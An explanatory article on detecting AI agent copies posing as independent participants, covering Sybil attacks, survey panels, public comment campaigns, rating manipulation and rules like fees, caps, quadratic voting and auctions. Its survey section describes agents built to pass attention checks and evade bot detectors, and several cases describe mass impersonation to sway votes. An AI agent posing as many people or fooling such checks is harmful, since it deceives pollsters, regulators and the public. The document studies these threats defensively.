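# Detecting many copies of one AI agent posing as independent participants

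## What does it mean for many accounts to be one AI agent?

In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities to a system that treats each as a separate participant. Online polls, product reviews and votes in internet communities treat accounts this way. Someone with 300 accounts can vote or post a review 300 times, and the other participants see what looks like 300 people. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, have made this much easier, because one person can run thousands of copies of an agent and open an account for each.

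One participant posing as many is called a Sybil attack, a term that predates AI agents. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. A computer in such a network gives the same file to several others, so that no single faulty machine can lose it. Douceur separated the entity (the actual participant) from the identity (the name under which it appears), and pointed out that a remote computer can observe only identities. If the five identities storing a file belong to one entity, that entity controls all five backups. Douceur also proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack stays possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the name, after *Sybil*, a 1973 book by Flora Rheta Schreiber about a woman diagnosed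 with multiple personalities.

### What an agent is, and what a copy costs

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, essentially a very large file of numbers (the weights) that turns input text into output text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which supplies instructions and tools and runs a loop in which the model proposes a step, the harness carries it out, for example by opening a web page or filling in a form, and then feeds the result back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a separate term, "scaffold", for the tools and memory. The distinction matters little for telling copies apart, so "harness" can cover both.

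Someone who has one working agent has nearly everything needed to run a thousand more. The same weights can serve many sessions at once, so a new copy needs only a new session with the same instructions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities near zero. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, write that starting another instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The number is a figure of speech, but the comparison is apt. Each copy still uses some computing power, but most of the remaining expense is in getting each account a phone number, a payment card and a plausible history.

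### Five meanings of "the same agent"

Suppose a town runs an online poll on closing its main street to cars and gets 1,000 answers. Of these, 300 come from AI agents running on one popular model, and all 300 are yes. People typed the other 700 themselves, and those split 300 yes to 400 no. The poll shows 600 to 400 in favour.

This could have happened in two ways. Perhaps 300 residents each told their own assistant to fill in the poll. In that case 60% of participants want the street closed, and the town should believe the result. Or perhaps one campaigner started 300 agents and gave each an account. Counting the campaigner once changes the tally to 301 to 400, or 43% in favour. Only the second case is a Sybil attack, though the answers may be identical in both.

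Whether the 300 accounts are "the same agent" depends on which of at least five kinds of sameness we mean.

An instance is one running process with its own conversation history. If a single instance drives two accounts, whatever it reads through one account is available when it uses the other. An operator with 300 accounts will usually run 300 instances, so the accounts need not share any memory.

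Two agents have the same model if they run on the same weights. But models can be the same to different degrees. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes models with identical weights from models that only descend from the same initial training run.

Accounts share a harness when they run the same software with the same instructions and tools. Two strangers who install the same open-source package share a harness. They may well change the instructions afterwards, and Otsuka and colleagues stress that everything at this level can be changed.

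The operator is the person or organisation that runs the copies and whose goal they serve. If 300 residents each use a popular assistant to answer a poll, each resident is the operator of one agent, and the company that hosts the assistant is not the operator. Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying an AI's actions to the responsible human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers.

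The human behind an account is usually its operator, but not always. An operator may be a firm with a hundred employees. A campaign might also pay 300 residents to let its agents answer a poll in their names. Those 300 accounts would have 300 real humans behind them but only one operator, and a rule of one account per human would allow them all.

| The 300 agent accounts share | if 300 residents run them | if one campaigner runs them |
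|---|---|---|
| a running instance | no | usually not |
| a model | yes | yes |
| a harness | often | usually |
| an operator | no | yes |
| a human behind them | no | usually |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) gives a longer list of six framings of an AI "self", including lineage and character. Arbel and colleagues also want a "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into units with stable goals of their own so that the law could penalise the right one. Those distinctions bear on what an AI is or how to hold it liable, but for a poll the relevant row is the operator.

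### Why identical answers prove little

Complete agreement among 300 accounts is reasonable grounds to suspect that they aren't independent if people run them, but much weaker grounds if they are run by agents on one model.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 requests for one-word answers, mostly eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave oak as their first answer. Across the 20 categories that can be compared, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the people's. A single model can be even more consistent, including on unusual choices. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. If 300 strangers ask their assistants to name a tree, nearly all of them will probably get "oak."

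A poll about a street is a different sort of question, and Parikh gave the models no system prompt, so they had no owner's opinions to draw on. Agents that know what their owners think would presumably vary more. Repetition also varies by model. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its later v3.2 did so in only 7. Sometimes people are more uniform than models. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named in only 2 of 820 answers. So anyone who wants to know how much honest agents agree has to measure it for the particular question and model.

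The same difficulty appears with longer texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported heavy repetition in open-ended answers, both within one model and across different ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the paper judged similarity by comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the original paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. They do not deny that models' answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The same objection applies to detecting copies. A high similarity score between two accounts means little until someone knows how similar agents with unrelated owners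 are when they answer the same question.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. They may have examined three separate bodies of evidence, or they may all have rewritten one credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method based only on the reports can, in general, distinguish these cases. He then tested a practical method, which groups similar reports and counts the groups, on reports that language-model agents wrote from synthetic documents. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the average number of groups by 1.425. A fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.040, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

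Bara is writing about evidence, not voting. If 300 residents all formed their view from one newspaper article, they supply roughly one article's worth of evidence about traffic, but they are still entitled to 300 votes. Bara's reasoning still applies if "operator" replaces "source". Both histories of the poll can produce the same 300 answers, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. That takes other information, such as when the accounts opened, who paid for them, or a credential that names the operator. A valid credential is not enough by itself, because the threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a "Sybil swarm" of agent identities that are each valid on their own.

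The central difficulty is that the harm comes from a shared operator, while most of the signals a website can collect, such as wording, timing, clicks and the form of its requests, come from the model and the harness. Working out which model drives an account is called model attribution, and inferring that two accounts have the same operator is called linking. Attributing two accounts to the same model does not establish that they have the same operator. Arbel and colleagues describe the problem in terms of goals, noting that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

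The rarer a setup is, the more strongly a match between two accounts suggests that they share an operator. Suppose an operator uses the same model and harness for every copy, and a share *q* of independent participants also use them. Finding that setup on two accounts multiplies the odds that they share an operator by 1/*q*. If 30% of independent participants use it, the odds rise about threefold, so a shared operator remains unlikely if it was very unlikely to begin with. If one in 10,000 uses it, the odds rise 10,000-fold. A match on a home-made harness with an odd quirk is therefore much stronger evidence than a match on a popular assistant.

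### Detecting, limiting and devaluing copies

A system can respond to copies in three ways, and they ask for different knowledge.

Detecting means finding the accounts that share an operator and then removing or discounting them. The town would search its 1,000 answers for signs of the campaigner. It would not have to change the poll or ask anyone for identity documents, but it would face the problem of inferring an operator from traces of a model.

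Limiting means capping how many accounts one party can get, for instance by requiring proof that each belongs to a different person. The town then needs a trustworthy way to check people, but it doesn't have to work out who is behind each answer. The cap also needs the right test for whether two accounts belong to the same party. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that uniqueness for agents might be based on model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits of money. A model fingerprint alone would admit one of the 300 residents and turn away the other 299.

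Devaluing means changing the rules so that extra accounts bring no advantage. If the town counted money pledged towards the works instead of the number of accounts in favour, a campaigner who split one budget among 300 accounts would gain nothing. The drawback is that richer residents would count for more. Reid and colleagues describe a milder version for reputation systems, where an agent can register several identities and have them praise one another. If every identity leads back to a verified person or firm, the system can let the extra identities remain but disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same one. Some proposals try to devalue copies without identity checks, by giving near-identical submissions no more influence than a single one. Bara notes that identical reports can result from independent observations. In the poll, such a rule would reduce 300 honest residents to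 one voice as readily as it would the campaigner's 300 accounts.

### How to score a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose the campaigner did run all 300 agents, and a detector flags 280 accounts, of which 210 are the campaigner's and 70 belong to honest residents. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 210 of 280, or 75%. Recall is the share of the operator's copies that the detector flags, here 210 of 300, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of honest participants that the detector flags, here 70 of 700, or 10%.

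Suppose a detector recognises the popular model without error and flags every account that uses it. If the campaigner runs the agents, the detector's precision and recall are both 100% and its false positive rate is zero. If 300 residents run them, every flag is wrong, so precision is zero and the false positive rate is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. The detector and the answers are the same in both cases. This detector will always get a perfect score on a test in which all the agents come from one operator and all the honest participants are people typing for themselves.

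## Where have AI copies already passed as many participants?

To show that AI copies have passed as many participants, an investigator has to establish that one operator controlled the accounts and that AI agents ran them. Few investigators have established both outside of experiments. A site's private records may show who owns the accounts but not whether AI wrote the posts. Tests for AI may detect an agent without identifying its operator.

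| Case | Setting | One operator behind many identities? | AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, 2026 | in the wild | yes, on average 88 agents per owner | the site did not check |
| Westwood's survey agent, 2025 | test | yes, by design | yes |
| Paid survey panels, 2026 | in the wild | unknown | probably some |
| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | in the wild | yes | no, mostly templates |
| Medicaid comments, 2019 | test on a live site | yes, by design | a language model wrote them and a script sent them |
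| California air rules, 2025–26 | in the wild | one firm sent many comments, some without consent | unclear |
| Washington State tax bill, 2026 | in the wild | unknown | unclear |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | simulation | yes, by design | not needed |

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. It drew wide attention in late January 2026, when it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz, provides the best evidence about who ran them. Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what it can access, but Moltbook had set no restrictions. The researchers could therefore read the whole database, including a table of about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents.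 Wiz alerted Moltbook on 31 January, and the site finished fixing the flaws early the next day.

The average of 88 is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. It would be the same if every owner had 88 agents, or if one owner had nearly 1.5 million and the rest had one each. Either was possible, because the site had no rate limit and anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple loop. Wiz did not report how the agents were spread among owners or how many of them ever posted. A large fleet also does not prove that its owner intended to deceive. An ownership table cannot show whether agents work together, as they would have to in the coordinated AI swarms that a 2026 article in *Science* warned about.

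It is also unclear how many of the "agents" were AI. Moltbook had no way to check, and a person could post as an agent by sending an ordinary web request. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone holding an access token exposed in the leak could act as the agent it belonged to. So even with a correct record of who owned an account, one could not be sure who had written a given post.

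Wiz could count owners only because the database was open. Ordinary visitors saw 1.5 million names. Some experienced observers were impressed, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who described the agents as "self-organizing."

### Surveys

Many researchers and some pollsters buy answers from online panels, companies that pay registered members small sums to fill in surveys. They add attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to screen out bots and careless people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passes almost all of these checks.

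Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the agent a new persona for each run, with an age, education, income, home state and party. He used a prompt of about 500 words to tell it to answer as that person would. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and kept a memory of its earlier answers. Separate software could operate the survey page with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, with 300 personas each given 20 attention checks, for a pass rate of 99.8%. One check had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model and hard for people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

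This was a test, and to save time Westwood ran most of it without the layer that imitates a person at a keyboard. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the answers looked right. It is little evidence of whether a panel would have noticed odd typing or an odd account history.

The 300 personas were in effect 300 copies of one agent, but their written answers about the country's most important problem differed widely, with an average similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means identical. A researcher who saw only one of these respondents would have had no reason for suspicion. As a group, they were more conspicuous. No persona endorsed either of two statements on a questionnaire that measures appetite for chaos, and 86.3% named China as America's main military rival.

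Westwood then calculated how many such respondents it would have taken to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, and between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough, or 0.6% to 3.3% of a sample that size. These numbers are low mostly because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 30 respondents, 31 fake answers for the other reverse the order. For the new lead to exceed the margin of error, it would have taken 55 to 97 fake answers.

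Westwood estimates that an answer costs five cents, so 52 answers cost $2.60. The published article kept both figures, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). But the five cents doesn't include the accounts, which are sold in a separate market, and a panel has to invite those accounts to the right survey. If a panel has 100,000 members and invites 1,600 at random, an operator needs about 3,250 accounts to get 52 answers into the sample. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle. He thinks surveys with open enrolment are most at risk, and that polls which pick people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

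Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that holds an account on a managed panel and takes surveys unaided. They write that Westwood demonstrated the second but warned about the third. An agent on a panel would have to build a credible history and get past checks that compare accounts across many surveys. PNAS, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their letter. One of the five critics works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it, but the distinction holds up regardless of those ties. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, since he says he published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them.

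#### How many agents are on the panels?

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often this happens in practice, and they disagree. The first, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, is a preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific that covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggested old-fashioned scripted bots. When Gordon's team had AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

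Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI agents completed in a trial, and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is good evidence that it can detect those five agents, but much weaker evidence that it can detect an agent built to avoid detection. Westwood also objected that outsiders cannot examine the tool.

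Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published 12 tests for AI agents and checked them by giving a survey containing them to 211 people in person. Five of the tests caught AI agents and rarely flagged people. One of the five checked for unnaturally fast or uniform typing, and two used instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the share was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on a service that recruits from Mechanical Turk.

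These rates are well above those in the Prolific study, but some of the failures came from people. A person can fail a test by looking up an answer and pasting it in, and the volunteers who took the survey in person while a researcher watched had less chance to do that. On Prolific itself, the failure rate was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. Mechanical Turk did much worse than the other platforms in both studies. It announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.

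Neither study shows how many agents went undetected, but Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, and the tests never caught the finished agent. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. The researchers conclude that such agents are probably rare because they lose money. That is persuasive about people who take surveys for the fee, but an operator who wants to change a poll's result does not need to earn the fee back. At $6.23 each, 52 answers would cost that operator about $324.

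The studies also don't show whether any of the respondents were copies. In the Mechanical Turk sample, 41 of the 100 respondents failed. These could have been 41 people who each had an agent do the work, or one operator with 41 accounts. Zhang and colleagues did find that the platforms with low failure rates enrol members in ways that seem to prevent anyone from launching agents in bulk.

Many survey-takers who look like bots are people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many of them may have been consulting a chatbot, which would damage a study of human thinking but create no extra participants. Before chatbots were common, the survey researcher Leib Litman traced apparent bots to people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money.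 He also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk account numbers for sale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Someone who buys several of these accounts can pose as several people without using AI.

### Public consultations

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider the relevant ones. It does not have to follow the majority, but a large number of comments on one side can look like public opinion. Most comment websites require little more than the text of the comment.

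The largest known case came in 2017, before language models could write a convincing letter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from favouring or blocking particular websites, and received 22 million comments. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that later text analysis found only about 800,000 of them likely to be unique and authentic. Much of the rest came from templates. A program took a sentence with eight slots and filled each with one of three near-synonyms, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Once analysts had worked out a template, they could identify all the comments made from it.

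Investigators did identify operators in this case. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that one college student had used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Telecom companies opposing net neutrality had hired firms that filed comments under the names of people who had never agreed, some of them dead. New York fined several of those firms in 2023, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticised the fines as far too small.

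In October 2019 Max Weiss tested comments generated without templates. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained it further on old public comments, and had it write about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 comments to the live federal website. He stopped once they made up more than half of the total (55.3% of 1,810) and then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people, after some training on easier examples, to tell the machine's comments from the others. They classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing.

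One operator posed as 1,001 commenters, and the website accepted every comment. The program was a simple script attached to a text generator, not an agent that plans its own steps. Submitting a comment form does not require planning, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether later campaigns used agents.

#### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy software. The board's agenda items usually draw fewer than half a dozen comments. The agency's cybersecurity staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending their messages, and three said they knew nothing about the ones sent in their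 names.

Despite its headline, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the Los Angeles Times, says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive described outreach to more than half a million people, so many of the emails may have come from residents who clicked a button to send a message they agreed with. Five replies are too few to establish what proportion of the emails were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, three denials would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%. In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

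A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. An AI software company sent at least 85 comments opposing a phase-out of gas water heaters, and ten of the named senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not authorised them. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), a writing-software company's summary of the newspaper's findings, describes the comments as form letters. That would be an odd use of a language model, whose main advantage over a template is that it can make every letter different. The ten confirmed denials are solid evidence that someone used people's names without permission. They don't show whether the other 75 letters were authorised, so they don't support the headline's claim that all 85 were fake.

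The Washington State case involves larger numbers and even less certainty. In February 2026, tens of thousands of people appeared to register online against SB 6346, a proposed tax on high incomes. The names included that of a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill. In a statement from Washington House Democrats (2026), a committee chair said early checks had found "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries. The Stranger reported 37,824 duplicate names, some appearing more than 100 times, and at least 100 people who said someone had impersonated them.

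That count came from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) objects that the group had examined only the entries opposing the bill. Without the same count for entries in favour, nobody can tell whether the opponents cheated or the system produces many duplicates on both sides. Wilson (2026) wrote in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. Yet a name entered 100 times suggests a crude script. A careful operator would have used each name once, so a search for duplicates would have found nothing.

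In all three cases, the clearest evidence of abuse came from real people who said they had not sent what appeared under their names. This kind of evidence does not exist when an operator makes up the names, because there is no real person to deny sending anything.

### Ratings

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues tested how many dishonest votes it would take to promote a chosen model. An attacker can learn to recognise the model from its answers and vote for it whenever it appears, but with more than 190 models on the site, it appeared in only about 1% of contests. It is quicker to rig contests between other models as well, which can help the chosen model because the rating formula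 calculates all the scores together. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, adding hundreds of well-chosen votes was enough to move a model up the ranking.

The researchers did this offline, so their result shows how vulnerable such a ranking is, but not that anyone has rigged one. The attack doesn't require AI agents, since a few patient people could cast several hundred votes. But agents would make it easier to repeat, and they could ask varied questions so that their sessions looked like those of ordinary visitors.

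Registries of AI agents have a similar weakness. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public entry where clients can leave feedback for others to read before hiring it. The proposal warns that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. Anyone can read the reviews and see which client address left them, but an address costs almost nothing to create and has no name attached.

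## Can rules alone keep copies out or make them worthless?

A site that can't tell who runs its accounts can still require each account to pass a demanding test or pay a fee, limit what an account may do, or change how it counts accounts so that extra ones have no effect. Tests and fees make copies harder or more expensive to run but rarely stop a determined operator. Some counting rules do make copies worthless, but most of them leave out much of what honest participants want.

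### Tests of resources

Douceur asked how a computer could establish that two strangers on a network are different parties if nobody vouches for them. The only direct evidence would be that they completed a task one party could not manage alone. So the tester gives every identity a task that uses most of an ordinary participant's resources, and accepts the identities that finish it.

The task can use up communication capacity, storage or computing power. In the computing version, the tester sends each identity a random number. The identity must find extra text that, when combined with the number, makes a hash function (a scrambling calculation with unpredictable output) produce a result ending in a certain number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. The tester can check an answer with a single calculation.

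A puzzle used to admit participants must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in the time allowed. Suppose a cheap phone needs one minute, and an operator owns hardware 1,000 times as fast. In that minute the operator can solve 1,000 puzzles and pass as 1,000 participants. In general, a party with *r* times the minimum resources can pass as *r* identities, rounded down, because it has at least the combined resources of that many of the weakest participants, each of whom could pass. Making the puzzle ten times harder would limit the operator to 100 identities, but it would also exclude the phone and every other device less than ten times as fast as the phone.

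Even that limit holds only if all the tests happen at once. If a site tests accounts as they sign up, the owner of the cheap phone can solve a puzzle for one account on Monday, another on Tuesday, and so on indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception. The site can have each identity store a large block of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so an operator can't reuse the space for another identity. But honest members would have to give up most of their storage for as long as they belonged.

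Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't reliably keep copies out either. Suppose a system admits anyone whom ten existing members have accepted. An operator who gets ten identities in can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even an operator with only the minimum resources can get many identities in if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the operator can present a different name to each of 100 groups of ten, one group at a time, and all 100 names will get the ten acceptances they need.

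These results identify the unrealistic assumptions in Douceur's theorem: all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and more others must vouch for an identity than there are cheaters in the system. When these assumptions don't hold, a system needs an authority to certify identities, possibly through personhood credentials. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. One file-storage network that Douceur discusses derived its members' identities partly from their internet addresses, so its security depended on the bodies that allocate addresses. A proposed change to the addressing system would have removed much of that protection.

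Resource tests may still be useful despite the theorem if a system can tolerate one party holding 20 identities, can test everyone simultaneously, and knows that nobody has more than 20 times the minimum resources. But someone can change that ratio in an afternoon by renting computing power by the hour.

### Deposits, fees and caps

A website can require money instead of computation. Suppose the town with the street poll holds one poll a month and requires a $10 deposit from every account, refunded when the account closes. A campaigner with 300 accounts has to deposit $3,000, which covers all 12 polls in a year. If the town instead charges a non-refundable $10 per account per poll, the campaigner pays $36,000 a year.

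Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, generalise this difference. They define C(*s*,*T*) as the least an operator must spend to keep the influence of *s* participants for *T* periods. An operator can divide some resources, such as mining hardware and financial stakes, among identities, move them between identities and reuse them in later periods. If influence depends only on the total amount of such a resource, the cost is at most *s* times the minimum stake, plus the expense of coordinating the identities. Other resources, such as a person's live participation or work that only a particular physical device can do, must be supplied separately for each identity, and the operator can't move or save them. The cost is then at least *s* × *T* times the minimum.

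In both classes, 300 identities need about 300 times the stake of one, but the classes differ in whether the operator has to pay again each period. Scarcity alone therefore does little against an operator who plans to stay.

There is little mathematics here, because the definition of the second class already requires every identity to spend again in every period. The cost function also counts only new spending, so it leaves out the interest lost on a deposit. At 5% a year, the campaigner loses $150 in interest each year on the $3,000 deposit, a recurring cost but a tiny one compared with $36,000.

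A bigger problem is that perhaps no real resource stays in the second class. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that people can rent out devices, sell verified identities and automate tasks meant for humans. AI agents such as Westwood's already automate such tasks, so a site that requires human attention for entry may require only computing time from an operator.

Honest participants have to pay the fees too. To deter a campaigner who would spend up to $3,000 on 300 accounts for a single poll, the town has to charge more than $10 per account. At that price, the 700 honest residents would have to pay over $7,000 in total, and some would stay away.

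A cap on what each account may do burdens honest users less, but it works only if accounts are hard to get. Maleki and colleagues note that an operator can bypass account-level limits by creating more identities, unless each limit is tied to something the operator can't duplicate.

A recent cap on scientific papers shows how easily people can pool their allowances. arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, often before journals have reviewed them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a temporary limit of two new papers a month for every submitter from 1 October. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can have different co-authors submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026)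 pointed out. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them under their real names, and an operator with 50 working accounts could submit 100.

Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone evaded the cap, since 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce the same total. Submissions might also have risen further without the cap, so it may have had some effect.

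Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit also holds back researchers who use AI to do real work faster, and that even rejected papers count towards it. The limit would hardly affect someone with 50 accounts, but a researcher with one account and three finished papers has to wait or find a co-author with a free slot.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to let people who care strongly about an issue have more say, but each extra vote costs more than the last. A participant pays *v*² credits for *v* votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. But a participant with ten accounts can get ten votes for 10 credits by buying one through each account. In general, spreading *v* votes evenly over *k* accounts costs *v*²/*k* credits.

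The rule is meant to make each extra vote cost more than the last, but a participant can avoid the increase by spreading votes across copies. With 100 credits, they can buy ten votes under one name or 100 votes under 100 names. The problem is worse if the system gives every account free credits, because each copy then also adds to the participant's budget.

Maleki and colleagues leave quadratic voting outside their theorem because influence grows with the square root of spending rather than in proportion to it. They say it penalises concentration, but this is true only if the system knows which accounts belong to the same voter. Otherwise, it penalises people who vote under one name rather than several.

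Charging a flat one credit per vote would remove the advantage of splitting, but it would favour the rich, as counting pledges of money does. Someone with 100 times the money could buy 100 times the votes, compared with only ten times under quadratic voting.

### Auctions

Splitting can also be profitable where participants bid real money. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell several items at once, chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids and charges each winner the loss their presence causes the other bidders. If each bidder uses only one name, none can do better than bidding what the items are worth to them.

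Suppose the auction offers two neighbouring market stalls. One bidder values each stall at 5, so 10 for both. A rival wants both or neither and offers 8 for the pair. If the first bidder uses one name, it wins both stalls and pays 8, because that is what the pair would have been worth to the rival.

Now the bidder enters under two names, each offering 5 for a different stall. Without the first name, the rival would win and the others would get a total value of 8. With it, the others get 5, the value of the second name's stall. The first name therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3. The second name pays 3 by the same reasoning, so the bidder's total payment falls from 8 to 6. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a similar example in which a second name lowers the bill from 12 to 10.

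By bidding more boldly, a bidder can get the stalls for free. If it bids 8 under each name, the others get 8 with or without the first name, so the first name pays zero, and so does the second. But the bidder needs to know roughly what the rival will offer. If the rival had offered 15, the two names would still have won with bids totalling 16, but each would have paid 7, and the bidder would have spent 14 on stalls worth 10.

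Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several different items can be both efficient, meaning that the items always go where their total value is highest, and false-name-proof, meaning that a bidder always does best by bidding honestly under one name. The proof has three cases, all of which the stalls can illustrate.

1. Two separate people each want one stall and value it at 5, while the rival offers 8 for both. An efficient auction gives the stalls to the two people. Either of them would still have won with a value of only 3.01, since 5 + 3.01 is more than 8, and the auction could not then have charged them more than 3.01. If it charges more to someone who bids 5, that person will pretend to value the stall at 3.01. So each pays at most 3.01.
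2. One person values each stall at 5. This person could pose as the two people in the first case and pay at most 6.02. To remove the temptation, the auction can't charge more than 6.02 under one name either.
3. One person values each stall at 3.50, or 7 for both. An efficient auction gives the stalls to the rival, who values them at 8. But this person can claim to value each stall at 5, win both, and pay at most 6.02 for something worth 7. Honest bidding is no longer the best choice, which contradicts the assumption.

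The problem arises because the rival wants both stalls or neither. If only the rival is present, a newcomer who wants one stall leaves the total value at 8. If another single-stall bidder is also present, the newcomer raises the total from 8 to 10. Yokoo and colleagues showed that a VCG auction is safe from copies when a newcomer never adds more value to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller one. Identical goods meet this condition if each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. A seller of interchangeable hours of computing time could therefore often use a VCG auction without worrying about copies, as long as it accepts only bids that follow this rule.

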